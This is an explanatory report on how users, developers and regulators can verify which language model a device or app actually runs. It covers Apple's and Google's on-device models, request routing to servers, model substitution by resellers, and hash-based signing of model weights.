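# Verifying which AI model a consumer app runs on a device

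## What does it mean to say that an app runs a particular model?

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using a large set of numbers called weights, which its developers set by training it on data. The biggest models run on servers, but smaller ones now run on phones and laptops and inside browsers. Google (2026) puts Gemini Nano, the model it supplies with Android, on over 140 million devices. Companies name the models they ship, and people rely on those names, such as developers who test an app against a particular model and safety researchers who publish results about one. Verifying an on-device model means checking that the model running on the device is the one its supplier named, including any further training the supplier gave it.

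In January 2026, Google and Apple (2026) jointly announced that Apple's next models "will be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci calls the resulting assistant, Siri AI, the "tentpole feature" of that release. Suppose an iPhone owner reads that Siri runs on Gemini and wants to check.

*Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* (Lovejoy, 2026) points out that Google uses "Gemini" both for a family of models and for the assistant on Android. At a press talk in June, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said that Apple does not use the assistant. He also said of the models that "we use none of the models that Google deploys to their customers", according to the transcript in 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*. Another Apple executive, Amar Subramanya, said that Apple trained four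 of its five new models on proprietary data and refined them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). MacRumors takes this to mean distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. A distilled model need not contain any of the original model's weights. So whether the owner's phone runs something "based on Gemini" depends partly on how "based on" is defined, which cannot be determined by measuring the phone.

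### What decides the answer

The weights do most of the work, together with the architecture, which is the fixed plan of calculations that uses them. Developers seldom ship the weights as they stood after the first round of training. They may produce a fine-tune, a version trained further on new data, and this can shift every number in the file. Or they leave the base weights alone and add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that suits the model to one task. A common kind is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA. If $W$ is one of the model's tables of weights, with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapter holds two thin tables, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the device computes with

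$$W' = W + BA$$

in place of $W$. Apple (2025) gave app developers a toolkit for training adapters with $r = 32$. For a table of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, such an adapter is about 3% of the size of the table it modifies. The base file stays identical to the last bit, and the assistant behaves differently. Apple tied each of these adapters to one version of its model, and has since dropped the scheme: a reply in the developer forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* ends support as of the 2026 operating systems.

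Phones have little memory, so makers also quantize their models, storing each weight at lower precision. Three billion weights take 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 0.75 gigabytes at 2 bits, the level to which Apple compressed most of its 2025 on-device model. Apple then trained adapters to recover lost quality, but still measured a drop of about 4.6% on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, alongside a gain of 1.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Apple presents the compressed model as the same model, whereas *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which proposes a test for models that companies serve over the internet, lists a quantized variant among the ways a provider can depart from the model it declared. Anyone who wants to check which model an app runs first has to decide whether a quantized version counts as the same model.

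The tokenizer cuts text into numbered pieces, called tokens, before the model's weights process it. Apple enlarged its tokenizer's vocabulary from 100,000 to 150,000 tokens for the 2025 generation of its models. A change like that can turn the same sentence into a different sequence of numbers.

An app surrounds the model with text and software that users rarely see. The system prompt contains instructions that an app or platform places before the user's own words. When an app wants structured output, Apple's framework for developers adds a description of the required format. Safety filters check the model's input and output, as in the architecture diagram in Google's *Gemini Nano* documentation. Apple uses separate guardrail models for different languages, so a refusal may come from a model other than the one being tested. Filters can change with the model or separately. For February 2026,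 Apple's *Foundation Models updates* lists both a new on-device model and revised guardrails meant to block harmless content less often. A developer who saw fewer refusals that month could not have told from the refusals alone which change was responsible.

The runtime is the software that carries out the calculations, and it can affect which of a model's weights are used. Apple's larger on-device model keeps 20 billion weights in flash storage, and the phone loads only some of them into working memory, using 1 to 4 billion at a time depending on the request. The same file can therefore produce different working models for two prompts.

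An owner who verified every file on a phone would still know nothing about the model that answers requests sent to a server. Apple's System Orchestrator, the software that coordinates Siri's work, handles some requests locally and sends more demanding ones to Apple's servers. According to MacRumors, the choice depends on how complex the request is and what personal context it needs.

### One name, several models

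A shared name determines few of these parts, so two phones can both run Gemini Nano and have no weights in common. According to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026), the name covers the versions Google has called nano-v2 and nano-v3, the latter on the Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26, and two editions of Gemini Nano 4, Fast and Full. Those two editions come from different sizes of Gemma 4, a Google model with publicly available weights.

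Apple's developers also use one name for the on-device model, but Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* documentation lists three versions of it: one for operating systems 26.0 to 26.3, one for 26.4 and one for 27.0. The model changes when a person updates the phone, even if the app stays the same. Since version 27, the model also depends on the hardware. In the forum thread *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware*, Apple confirms that all devices previously had the same model and that the most powerful ones now get a larger one.

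In another forum thread, *Foundation Models tool-calling differs significantly*, a developer describes running the same 50 cases on an iPhone 16 and an iPhone 17 Pro Max, with the same test version of iOS 27 and the same app, prompt and data. The iPhone 16 finished 30 cases and made 222 tool calls, which are requests from the model to other software. The iPhone 17 Pro Max finished 49 with 67 calls. The developer wondered whether to report a bug. Apple answered that the iPhone 16 runs a 3-billion-weight model and the iPhone 17 Pro Max runs the 20-billion-weight model, and that an app can check which one it has by reading a property named `variant`.

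That is one person's test on unfinished software, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The exchange with the maker is still informative. The measurements showed that something differed but could not distinguish a different model from a fault in the runtime or a change in the filters, and it took a statement from the maker to do so.

### System models and bundled models

A checker's access to a model depends on who supplied it. A system model comes with the operating system or browser, and apps call it. On Android, a system service called AICore downloads and updates Gemini Nano, and apps share one copy. AI Engineer, a conference organiser, reports that Google's speakers, Muntenescu and Gaymond, compared AICore to a managed cloud service: the developer supplies a feature and a prompt, and the service gets the model onto the device, runs it and picks optimizations to suit the hardware.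 The speakers contrasted this with LiteRT, Google's software for running models that developers choose and customize.

A bundled model is one that an app ships with or downloads for its own use. Apple allows both. Since June 2026, its framework has accepted other companies' models through the same programming interface as its own, whether they run on the device or on a server. Apps can also switch models partway through a conversation, a feature that Apple's *What's new in AI & machine learning* advertises to developers.

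A developer who bundles a model with an app has the model file, so they can examine it, fingerprint it before release and keep the same version for years. A developer who uses a system model has only its name and, on Apple's devices, the `variant` label. The label is good enough for adjusting a prompt to suit the larger or smaller model, as Apple recommends. But Apple's own software reports the label, so it isn't independent evidence about the weights.

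### The vocabulary of checking

A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used formula, produces 256 bits whatever the size of the file. Changing one bit of one weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A hash is useful only when compared with another hash.

To sign a file digitally, the signer uses a secret private key to compute a signature over the file's hash. The signer also publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the signature matches the file. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key approved the file, but someone still has to vouch for who that holder is.

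A reference value is the published hash or measurement that a checker compares with their own result. How much a match proves depends on where the reference value came from. If one website supplies both the file and the hash, a match rules out little more than a damaged download, because anyone who could replace the file could probably replace the hash too. Tests of behaviour also need a trusted reference. *One Token Is Enough* assumes that the tester can query a copy of the declared model on a service they trust, such as the developer's own.

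A transparency log is a public record that a company can add entries to but cannot alter or remove them from without being noticed. Most such logs arrange hashes in a structure called a Merkle tree. If a company logs the hash of every model it releases, and devices refuse models that are missing from the log, the company cannot secretly give one user a special version.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that hardware isolates from the main operating system. The isolation should hold even if an intruder controls the rest of the phone. Examples include Apple's Secure Enclave and the TrustZone-based environments in many Android phones. The manufacturer builds secret keys into the chip, where ordinary software cannot read them.

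In remote attestation, the device's hardware uses a key of this kind to sign a report on the software the device loaded. A remote party then checks the signature and compares the report's contents with reference values. The report covers only what its designers chose to measure. If measurement stops at the operating system, the report is evidence about a model file loaded later only to the extent that the operating system checks that file.

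### Four claims in one sentence

"This phone runs model X" can mean at least four things, and people who argue about such a sentence often have different meanings in mind.

The weakest version of the claim is that the model file on the phone is identical to one that somebody released. Comparing the file's hash with a trustworthy reference value is enough to check this. The comparison doesn't show who released the file or what is in it. It also misses any adapter, tokenizer or system prompt stored outside that file, unless the checker hashes those too.

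The claim that the file came from the named maker is about a person or company, so verifying it requires a signature and a sound reason to believe that the signing key belongs to that maker. The claim can be true even if the maker is dishonest, since a company can sign a file and describe it wrongly.

Another kind of claim concerns lineage, meaning that a file is derived from a named base model. Chou and Chang (2026) make such a claim in *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*, where they call Gemma 4 the foundation for the next generation of Gemini Nano. Comparing hashes cannot support it, because further training changes the weights and therefore the hash. Supporting it would require either a record of the training steps, signed by someone who knows them, or a comparison between the derived model and its base. Gemma's weights are public, so a person who could read out the weights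 of Gemini Nano 4 could compare the two. The weights of Google's frontier Gemini models are not public, so even full access to the phone would not let an outsider make that comparison for Siri. If Apple used only Gemini's outputs, there might be no inherited weights to find.

The claim that matters most to the iPhone owner is that this file produced this answer. An unaltered, properly signed file can sit in storage while a server or a second model writes the reply, so the evidence has to concern the run itself. *AttestLLM* (2025), one attempt to supply this evidence, hides a device-specific pattern, called a watermark, in the model's weights. Code in the TEE checks the watermark at intervals, and a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, ensures that the model running in the ordinary part of the processor is the one the TEE verified.

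People without access to the hardware can only study the model's answers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study this problem for server models. They use "model provenance integrity" to refer to the link between an advertised name and the system that responds. They note that different behaviour alone does not identify a different model. A pattern of answers that matches another known model supports an identification without proving it, and a pass during one period of testing does not show that the provider will serve the same model afterwards.

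### Who checks, and whom they have to trust

| Who checks | What they can examine | Whom they must trust |
|---|---|---|
| User | Answers, settings and published statements | The platform, and the developer of any app with a bundled model |
| App developer | The file of a bundled model; for a system model, its answers and any label the operating system reports | The platform, and whoever supplied the bundled file |
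| Platform | The system model and its training records; the apps it distributes | Its own staff and suppliers, and developers whose apps fetch models later |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand, and the results of its own tests | The company that hands over the material, unless the regulator can test it independently |

The strongest evidence of misleading names comes from resellers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls it model substitution when a provider secretly uses a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. The expected motive is money, since a smaller or more heavily compressed model costs less to run. Zhang and colleagues found 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell indirect access to well-known models, and tested three of them closely. Of 24 endpoints (individual models on offer), 11 failed a fingerprint test, and another three gave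 answers that differed greatly from the official model's. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82%, while the models that the three services sold under that name scored about 37%.

Those figures cover servers that people reached through middlemen in an unregulated market, so they don't show how often phone apps do the same. The incentive also differs, because computation on a phone drains the user's battery. A developer might still use a smaller model than the advertised one to save download size or memory, or send some requests to a server while describing the app as local. Some frameworks let an app switch models mid-conversation, for good reasons, so a single model name in the app's description may account for only part of what the user reads.

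The platform is the hardest party to check, and much of the research on protecting models inside phones is aimed at a different opponent. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers from 2019 to 2025. Half of the defences it found protect intellectual property by stopping people from stealing or copying the model, although only about a quarter of the papers on attacks deal with that threat. *AttestLLM* is a defence of this kind. Its watermark lets a model's rightful owner confirm that a device is running a legitimate copy, which is different from letting the phone's owner confirm what the model's maker installed.

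Apple designs the iPhone's chip, writes its operating system, trains its system model and reports which variant of that model is running. A check that relies on Apple's keys and reference values can detect tampering with the model file by a third party. The iPhone's owner would need evidence that Apple does not control to detect a false report from Apple.

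## What do device makers tell users and developers about the model?

Apple's fullest account of its 2026 models is a research post from June, which describes five models that make up the third generation of Apple Foundation Models (AFM). Two of them run on the device, AFM 3 Core with 3 billion weights and AFM 3 Core Advanced with 20 billion. The other three run on servers in Private Cloud Compute, a system Apple designed to answer requests without storing them.

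Apple has also told developers which devices get which model. According to the forum thread *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware*, Core Advanced runs on the iPhone Air, the iPhone 17 Pro and Pro Max, the M5 Vision Pro headset, and iPads with an M4 chip or later and Macs with an M3 chip or later, both with at least 12 gigabytes of memory. All other devices that support Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its AI features, run Core. Anyone who knows their hardware and operating system version can therefore look up the name and size of the model Apple says they have.

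They will learn much less about how Apple made it. In the post, Apple names broad kinds of training data, including public information, licensed data and synthetic data, and says it did not use users' private data. It also says it trained the models on TPUs, chips designed by Google. Apple writes that it "compressed our models substantially", but doesn't give the number of bits per weight. The technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) gives that number for the previous generation.

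The results in the post come from Apple's own graders, who compared the new models' answers with those of the old models. They preferred the new Core on 45.6% of text prompts and its 2025 predecessor on 23.3%. These results can help a developer decide whether to adopt the model, but they give an outsider nothing to reproduce, because the prompts are Apple's and the post has no scores on public benchmarks. A published benchmark score is a weak reference value, because anyone can run the same questions and check whether they get roughly the same score.

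Apple promised benchmarks in a technical report "later this summer", but does not appear to have published the report as of early December 2026. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) wrote in late October that Apple had not published a model card for Core Advanced either, and put one together from Apple's statements and observations of a Mac. Apple does publish some of what a model card would contain. Its developer guide, according to Simon, recommends the on-device model for tasks such as summarizing and classifying text, and advises against using it for basic math, code or logical reasoning.

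### Whether Apple's models are Gemini

Apple calls the five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google", and its research post never mentions Gemini. In January, Google and Apple had jointly said the coming models would be based on Gemini. Reporters have drawn different conclusions from the two descriptions.

On the day of the announcement, MacRumors' *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (2026) described the models as jointly developed using the technologies behind Gemini. The next day, the site ran a headline stating that they contain "none" of Google's Gemini Assistant. The headlines can both be true, because the first is about models and the second is about an assistant, but a reader could easily take the second as a correction. Lovejoy writes that both Siri AI and Google's assistant use Gemini models. AppleInsider's *Apple's new Foundation Models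 don't contain a drop of Gemini* disagrees about Apple's models. It accepts that Gemini helped Apple build them, through distillation and training, but concludes that the result is "Apple software all the way down".

All of this coverage rests on a few sentences from Apple's executives. On its own, Federighi's statement that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its customers rules out an off-the-shelf Gemini, but not a model that Google adapted from Gemini only for Apple. Subramanya's account of refining models on Gemini's outputs narrows the possibilities for four of the five models, including both on-device ones. It does not cover the fifth, the server model AFM 3 Cloud Pro. In 9to5Mac's transcript, Subramanya compares that model's quality to that of Google's frontier Gemini models but does not explain how Apple made it.

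Apple writes that all its new models, including those on the phone, "shared a common initial foundation" before it specialized them, but it doesn't say who trained that foundation or what weights the training started from. If Apple trained it from scratch, the on-device models inherited none of Gemini's weights, and AppleInsider is right. If the foundation began as a Gemini model, "based on Gemini" is literally true. Subramanya's wording fits the first reading better, but AppleInsider's claim that Apple has confirmed "pure Apple technology and code" goes further than anything in the transcript. Outside observation hasn't settled the question. Simon reports that the tokenizer is the only part of Google's contribution that outsiders can measure.

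Developers can choose to use Gemini itself in an iPhone app. Apple's *Foundation Models framework*, an overview for developers, lists Claude and Gemini among the server models that apps can call. Two apps on one phone might offer writing features that look the same, even though one uses Apple's model and the other uses Google's. Users would depend on the developers to tell them which model each app uses.

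### Versions that an app cannot choose

Developers of ordinary software can usually pin a component, which means fixing the version their program uses until they decide to change it. In the forum thread *For Model Control & Metadata*, a developer asks Apple for a way to pin an app to one version of the on-device model, and how often Apple changes the weights. An Apple engineer answers that developers currently can't pin the model, and gives no schedule for the changes. Apple recommends using its Evaluations framework, which runs a fixed set of test cases, to find out what an update has broken.

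A reply in another thread, *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, adds that apps cannot ask the system for the model's version. The `variant` property that Apple staff recommended to the developer with two iPhones distinguishes the larger model from the smaller one, but it doesn't identify the version of either. Core, for example, may have different weights on different releases of the operating system. To find the version, a developer checks the operating system's version number and looks up the matching model in Apple's documentation. The sample code in Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* also relies on the operating system's version, using one prompt for 26.4 or later and another for 26.0 to 26.3.

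That inference is sound as long as Apple changes the model only in the releases it lists. If Apple changes the model in any other way, an app can find out independently only by noticing that the model's answers have changed.

Apps can also choose between two versions of the model at any given time, according to Apple's documentation: a base version and one specialized for tasks such as tagging content. Apps use both through the same class, `SystemLanguageModel`. The documentation doesn't describe how Apple specialized the second version.

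Old versions of the model are hard to get back. Apple tells developers that it is "essential" to record what their prompts produce before a model update, because Apple includes the older model only as part of its beta program, which tests unfinished releases. Once users update, a developer who kept no record has nothing to compare the new answers with. Similarly, a researcher who wants to repeat a published experiment on the model in version 26.3 needs a device that still runs that version.

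An app's prompts, like its model, can change without notice. In the same guide, Apple suggests that developers keep their prompts on a server and have the app fetch the latest ones when it starts. This lets them fix a bad prompt quickly or try a new one on a small share of users. Two people with the same phone, operating system and app version may therefore be getting answers to different instructions, and neither would have any reason to suspect it.

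### Gemini Nano

Google's help page for phone owners, *About Android AICore*, names the model as Gemini Nano but gives no version. It lists what the model does, such as proofreading, summarizing recordings and detecting scam messages. In answer to a question about storage, it explains that AICore downloads new versions of a model in the background. The phone keeps both the old version and the new one for up to three days, so that it can revert at once if the new one causes errors, and then deletes the old one.

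The extra storage is the only sign of a model change that the page mentions. Apple's model changes are easier to notice because they come with numbered iOS updates that the owner installs. The Android version doesn't identify the model, because AICore replaces the model separately. During those three days, knowing that a new model has reached the phone isn't enough to tell which model is in use.

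Developers get more information, including Google's documentation of which phones support which generation of Gemini Nano. Keverenge (2026), in *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?*, reports that in late August Google added the first seven phones with Gemini Nano 4: the Pixel 11, 11 Pro, 11 Pro XL and 11 Pro Fold, and Samsung's Galaxy Z Flip 8, Z Fold 8 and Z Fold 8 Ultra. Google's ML Kit, the toolkit Android apps use to call Gemini Nano, also has a function that returns the base model's name, such as "nano-v3". This name, like Apple's `variant`, is the platform's own label.

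A phone's features don't reliably show which model it has. All seven phones support Nano 4, but Keverenge notes that only the Pixels have Rambler, which tidies up dictated speech, and Create My Widget, which builds a home-screen panel from a description. A Samsung owner who noticed they were missing might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the phone had an older model.

Google has been more specific than Apple about which model its on-device models come from. According to 9to5Google, Nano 4 Fast is based on Gemma 4 E2B, and Nano 4 Full is based on the larger Gemma 4 E4B. Google told developers that code they wrote for Gemma 4 during the preview would work automatically on phones with Nano 4. Gemma's weights are public, so a developer can try a prompt on the stated base model, but the answers may differ from the phone's. A model "based on" Gemma 4 could have had further training, adapters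 or quantization, and a developer who saw a difference could not tell whether it came from one of these or from a different base model.

### Windows and Chrome

Microsoft supplies a small language model called Phi Silica with Copilot+ PCs, its category of Windows computers with AI hardware. As of 2025, Windows updated the model automatically as one of several "AI components", each with its own version number. Owners could find the version number and a support article number in the update history in Settings. The articles gave the version and processor type, and typically described the change only as "improvements".

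Chrome can download Gemini Nano for websites and its own features to use. It has had a diagnostic page that shows the name, version and size of the downloaded model, but the page is intended mainly for developers, and ordinary users are unlikely to come across it.

With these version numbers, Windows shows users more on screen than Apple or Android does. Two Windows users whose computers behave differently can compare numbers, and a user who records the number can tell when Microsoft has replaced the model. Users still can't tell from the numbers what either version contains.

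### Was the answer computed on the device at all?

A label for the on-device model is irrelevant if a server wrote the answer. Google states that for AICore tasks such as summarizing notes or suggesting replies, personal data never goes to the cloud, and that the features work in airplane mode. The phone's owner can test whether a feature works offline. If it does, the phone must have a model that can answer, but the test doesn't show which model answers when the phone is online.

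Apple makes no such promise for its assistant, because it designed Siri to use both. In 9to5Mac's transcript, Subramanya says the goal is to match each request to "the model which provides the best response at the lowest latency". Federighi adds that Siri uses Apple's World Knowledge Service for current events and other facts about the world. Some answers therefore depend on information from outside the phone, whichever model generates them.

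Even developers who follow Apple closely can be unsure where a request goes. In *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, somebody asks whether including an image in a prompt can move the request from the device to a server. An Apple engineer answers that an image "does not change the model servicing the request". Divya Ravi, a senior iOS engineer summarizing what Apple staff had said at the company's June conference, replies in the same thread that an image can move the request, and suggests testing it. Apple's engineer is presumably right about Apple's framework, but Ravi came away from Apple's own sessions with the opposite impression.

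### The study by Dittmar and colleagues

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed independent evidence of where Apple devices send AI requests. They examined the software on the devices that handles these requests, then put thousands of test questions to the server model. They studied the generation before AFM 3.

When Apple's AI features on macOS 15.4 were checked one at a time, seven of the fourteen used the server.

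| Where the request went | Writing Tools | Mail | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the Mac | Proofread; Rewrite; Make Friendly, Professional or Concise | Automatic preview summaries | Image generation; Genmoji; photo cleanup |
| Went to Apple's servers | Summarize; Create Key Points; Make List; Make Table; custom instructions | Summarize; Smart Reply | None |

Users would find it hard to guess which tasks the Mac handles itself. It generated a picture on the device but sent an email away to be summarized, even though generating a picture sounds like heavier work. Rewrite and Summarize, neighbouring buttons in the same menu, used models in different places.

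Dittmar and colleagues found that a background process on the device chose which model to use, that the system did not tell the user about the choice, and that there was no setting for using local models only. The closest option is to turn off Apple Intelligence altogether, which users can do, according to an Apple reply in the forum thread *Foundation Models as part of OS*.

According to the feature list in Dittmar and colleagues' study, the automatic summaries in Apple Mail's previews run locally, and only summaries that a user requests go to a server. One sentence in the study overstates what is sent, saying that once a user enables Apple's AI, all their emails are summarized and so go to a server. The list is more specific than that sentence, and it supports the narrower claim.

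Each request from the device to the server also includes fields specifying the model, adapter and tokenizer. So Apple's software kept track of which adapter belonged to which task but never displayed this information on screen.

### Whether the server model stayed the same

From December 2025 to early March 2026, Dittmar and colleagues ran two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, on the server model. Google and Apple announced their collaboration in the middle of that period. To check whether the model had changed, the researchers repeated some earlier requests. They got the same results and concluded that the model had stayed the same throughout.

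This is reasonable evidence against a large change. Its strength depends on details the study leaves out, such as how many requests the researchers repeated and whether they compared the full text of the answers or only the chosen letters. Word-for-word agreement across long answers would be hard to explain if the weights had changed. Agreement on letters would be weaker evidence, because two models of similar ability choose the same letter on most questions. The researchers also tested the base server model with one group of settings, so the reruns provide little evidence about the adapters Apple uses for particular features. The outcome was unsurprising because the January announcement concerned a future generation of models, which Apple presented in June.

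### The benchmark gap

Dittmar and colleagues also used these tests to compare the model they reached with the one Apple had described. For its 2024 MMLU results, Apple used 5-shot prompting, in which the tester shows the model five solved examples before the real question. When the researchers did the same, the server model scored noticeably below Apple's figures. They also tried chain-of-thought prompting without examples, where the model reasons step by step before choosing an answer. This raised the score to between Apple's 2024 and 2025 results.

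The researchers offer four explanations for the gap. They and Apple may have used different variations of the MMLU questions. Their setup and model configuration may have differed from Apple's. Apple may have prompted the model differently; it did not state its method for the 2025 results. Or the model on Apple's servers may differ slightly from the one whose scores Apple published, perhaps because Apple had optimized the server model.

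Only the last of these would mean that the name no longer matched the model, and the study cannot separate it from the others. Dittmar and colleagues suspect that several causes worked together, and that configuration and setup mattered most. Their data support this. Changing only the prompting moved the same model's score from clearly below Apple's results to among them. Some of the failures on MMLU-Pro were answers outside the expected format. The model gave several answers at once on biology and health questions, and on physics, chemistry and engineering questions it sometimes reasoned in a loop without finishing. How often this happens, and how a tester scores it, can depend on settings that Apple knew and the researchers had to guess.

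A benchmark score can serve as a reference value only if the maker publishes the exact questions, prompts and settings along with it. Otherwise, even a careful outsider who gets a different score can't tell whether the model or the test was changed.

### Whether it was Apple's own model

Dittmar and colleagues also asked whether the server model was really Apple's. In July 2025 they gave it, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek 31 versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The models disagreed on 14 of the 31 versions. In one, the choice was between five lobsters and a cat, and only Apple's model sacrificed the cat.

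In another experiment, the researchers gave Apple's model identical résumés under different names. It declined to choose between them, and when they forced it to, it picked whichever came first. Bloomberg had earlier found racial preferences in ChatGPT with a similar test. The researchers see these differences as further evidence that Apple trained its own model rather than adopting an existing one such as Gemini.

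Disagreement on 14 trolley problems is weak evidence that two models have different bases, because further training changes how a model answers moral questions, and a system prompt can too. The results make it unlikely that Apple was passing requests to an unmodified Gemini or ChatGPT, but they have no bearing on the models that Apple released a year later.

### What has changed since

Apple has replaced the models that Dittmar and colleagues tested, so the features they list may not hold for the current release. Apple now runs two general text models on servers, AFM 3 Cloud and AFM 3 Cloud Pro. AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres as an extension of Private Cloud Compute, and Apple states that the same privacy guarantees apply there. How far an outsider can check those guarantees depends on Private Cloud Compute's attestation.

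When the researchers did their work, outside developers had no official way to call Apple's server model, which is one reason only Apple had published benchmarks of it. Apple's change log for June 2026 lists a new class, `PrivateCloudComputeLanguageModel`, that lets apps call the model directly. According to Simon, an app has to select the server model explicitly. A developer who uses Apple's framework therefore knows whether a request leaves the phone and could tell the user. In Siri and Apple's other built-in features, Apple's software still makes that choice.

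Choosing the server does not by itself determine which model on it handles a request. In the thread *Use different model in foundation model*, a developer asks how to make sure a request reaches Cloud Pro rather than the regular Cloud model, and whether the deepest reasoning setting guarantees this or Apple's servers decide. The only property the developer had found to check was a list of the model's capabilities.

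Apple doesn't notify users when they press the button, but those who know about the Apple Intelligence Report can find out afterwards. The report is in the privacy settings on iPhones and Macs. It lists the requests that the device sent to Private Cloud Compute over the last 15 minutes or seven days, and users can export it as a file. Dittmar and colleagues mention that users can also review logs on their devices to check the software status of Apple's servers.

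Apple's report is the best evidence a user can get, without special tools, of whether the phone sent an email elsewhere to be summarized. An entry is good evidence that a request went out, since Apple has no obvious motive to invent one. A missing entry is weaker evidence that the phone did the work itself, because Apple makes both the software that decides where requests go and the software that writes the report.

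## What do a hash and a signature of the weights prove?

Anyone who can read a model file can compute its hash, because the hash comes from the file itself, unlike a label reported by the maker's software. For example, a developer who downloads a 5-gigabyte open-weight model to bundle with an app can check whether its SHA-256 hash matches the one on the maker's website.

Nesbitt (2026), discussing ordinary software packages in *Signing is for the bad days*, says a stored hash can show that the bytes haven't changed since someone recorded the hash, but not that they were the right bytes to begin with. A signature partly addresses this by linking the hash to a person or company.

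### Hashing a large file in pieces

A device has to read a whole file to compute its ordinary SHA-256 hash, which is slow if it does so each time it opens 5 gigabytes of weights. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page describes a faster method that uses a Merkle tree. Linux splits the file into 4,096-byte blocks and hashes each one. Each hash is 32 bytes, so 128 fit in a block. Linux packs the hashes into new blocks, hashes those, and repeats until one block remains. The hash of that block is the root.

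For a file of 5 billion bytes, the numbers are:

| Part | Contents | 4 KB blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Weight file | The weights | 1,220,704 |
| Bottom level of the tree | One hash for each block of the file | 9,537 |
| Middle level | One hash for each bottom-level block | 75 |
| Top level | One hash for each middle-level block | 1 |

The root is the 32-byte hash of the top block. The tree takes up 9,613 blocks, or about 39 megabytes, which adds 0.8% to the size of the file.

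If one bit of one weight changes, about half of the 256 bits in the hash of its block flip on average. That hash is one of the 128 in a bottom-level block, so the hash of that block changes too. The change passes in the same way through one middle-level block and the top block to the root. The other 1,220,703 blocks of the file keep their old hashes, so anyone who has the old and new trees can follow the mismatches down from the root to the block that changed.

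The tree also lets a device check part of a file without reading the rest. To check one block of weights, the device hashes that block and the three tree blocks above it, 16 KB in all, and compares the result with the root. Linux verifies data this way when reading it from storage, and the read fails if the data doesn't match. Android uses a hash tree to check large parts of the operating system as they load.

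A root hash alone is ambiguous, because a 4 KB file that contained exactly the top block of the tree would have the same root as the 5-gigabyte file. Linux therefore computes its final fingerprint from a short record that includes the root, the file size and the block size. That fingerprint differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 hash. Two people can hash the same file correctly and get different values, so a publisher has to state the method along with the hash.

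The tree also doesn't protect against someone who can replace the file, because that person can build a new tree to match. Trusted software has to compare the fingerprint with a signed value.

### From hashes to a signed manifest

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, a configuration file and the tokenizer. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, has developed a format for signing them together, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that is stored beside the model and doesn't change the model's own files. The signature file contains a manifest, which lists every file with its hash, and a digital signature that covers the whole manifest. It can also include annotations.

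Signing each file separately would be simpler, but someone could then pair a genuine tokenizer from one release with genuine weights from another, and every signature would still be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a single signed manifest partly for this reason.

The documentation for Red Hat's *rh model signing*, a version of the OMS software, sets out the procedure:

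1. The signer's software hashes every file in the model's folder. It can also hash a very large file in pieces.
2. It writes a list that pairs each file's path with its hash, and signs the list.
3. The checker's software verifies that the signature is valid and comes from the signer the checker expects.
4. It hashes the checker's own copy of the files and compares the results with the signed list. Any difference means that the check has failed.

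The checker has to trust the verification software. According to Sigstore's *Releases* notes for the project, version 1.0.1 fixed a bug in which the command-line tool could report that verification had passed when it had failed. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* advises users to check the hash of the verification tool itself before installing it.

### Whose signature is it?

OMS does not specify how a checker learns who holds a signing key. A maker can publish a bare public key or use a certificate, which is a signed document linking a key to a name. NVIDIA uses a certificate, which users download from its website. Users therefore rely on the website to supply the right certificate and on NVIDIA to keep its private key safe. If a long-lived key leaks, whoever obtains it can sign anything in the company's name.

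Sigstore, a set of free tools and services for signing software, lets a signer log in instead of keeping a long-lived key. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a key to that identity for a short time. The signer uses the key to sign the manifest, and Sigstore records the signing in a public transparency log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows in its examples that the checker has to enter the identity and login provider they expect. IBM's *Signature verification* page gives users of its Granite models the IBM email address to check for.

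A company could sign two versions of a model, record both in the log and send one of them to a single customer, whose check would succeed. Google, which helped develop the signing software, therefore went too far when it wrote in April 2025 that the log rules out giving different users different versions, so that "any user would get the exact same model". The extra signature would be visible in the log, but somebody would have to look for it. Red Hat advises signers to watch the log for unexpected uses of their identity. This would catch an impostor, but outsiders would also have to watch the log to catch a signer who issued two versions on purpose.

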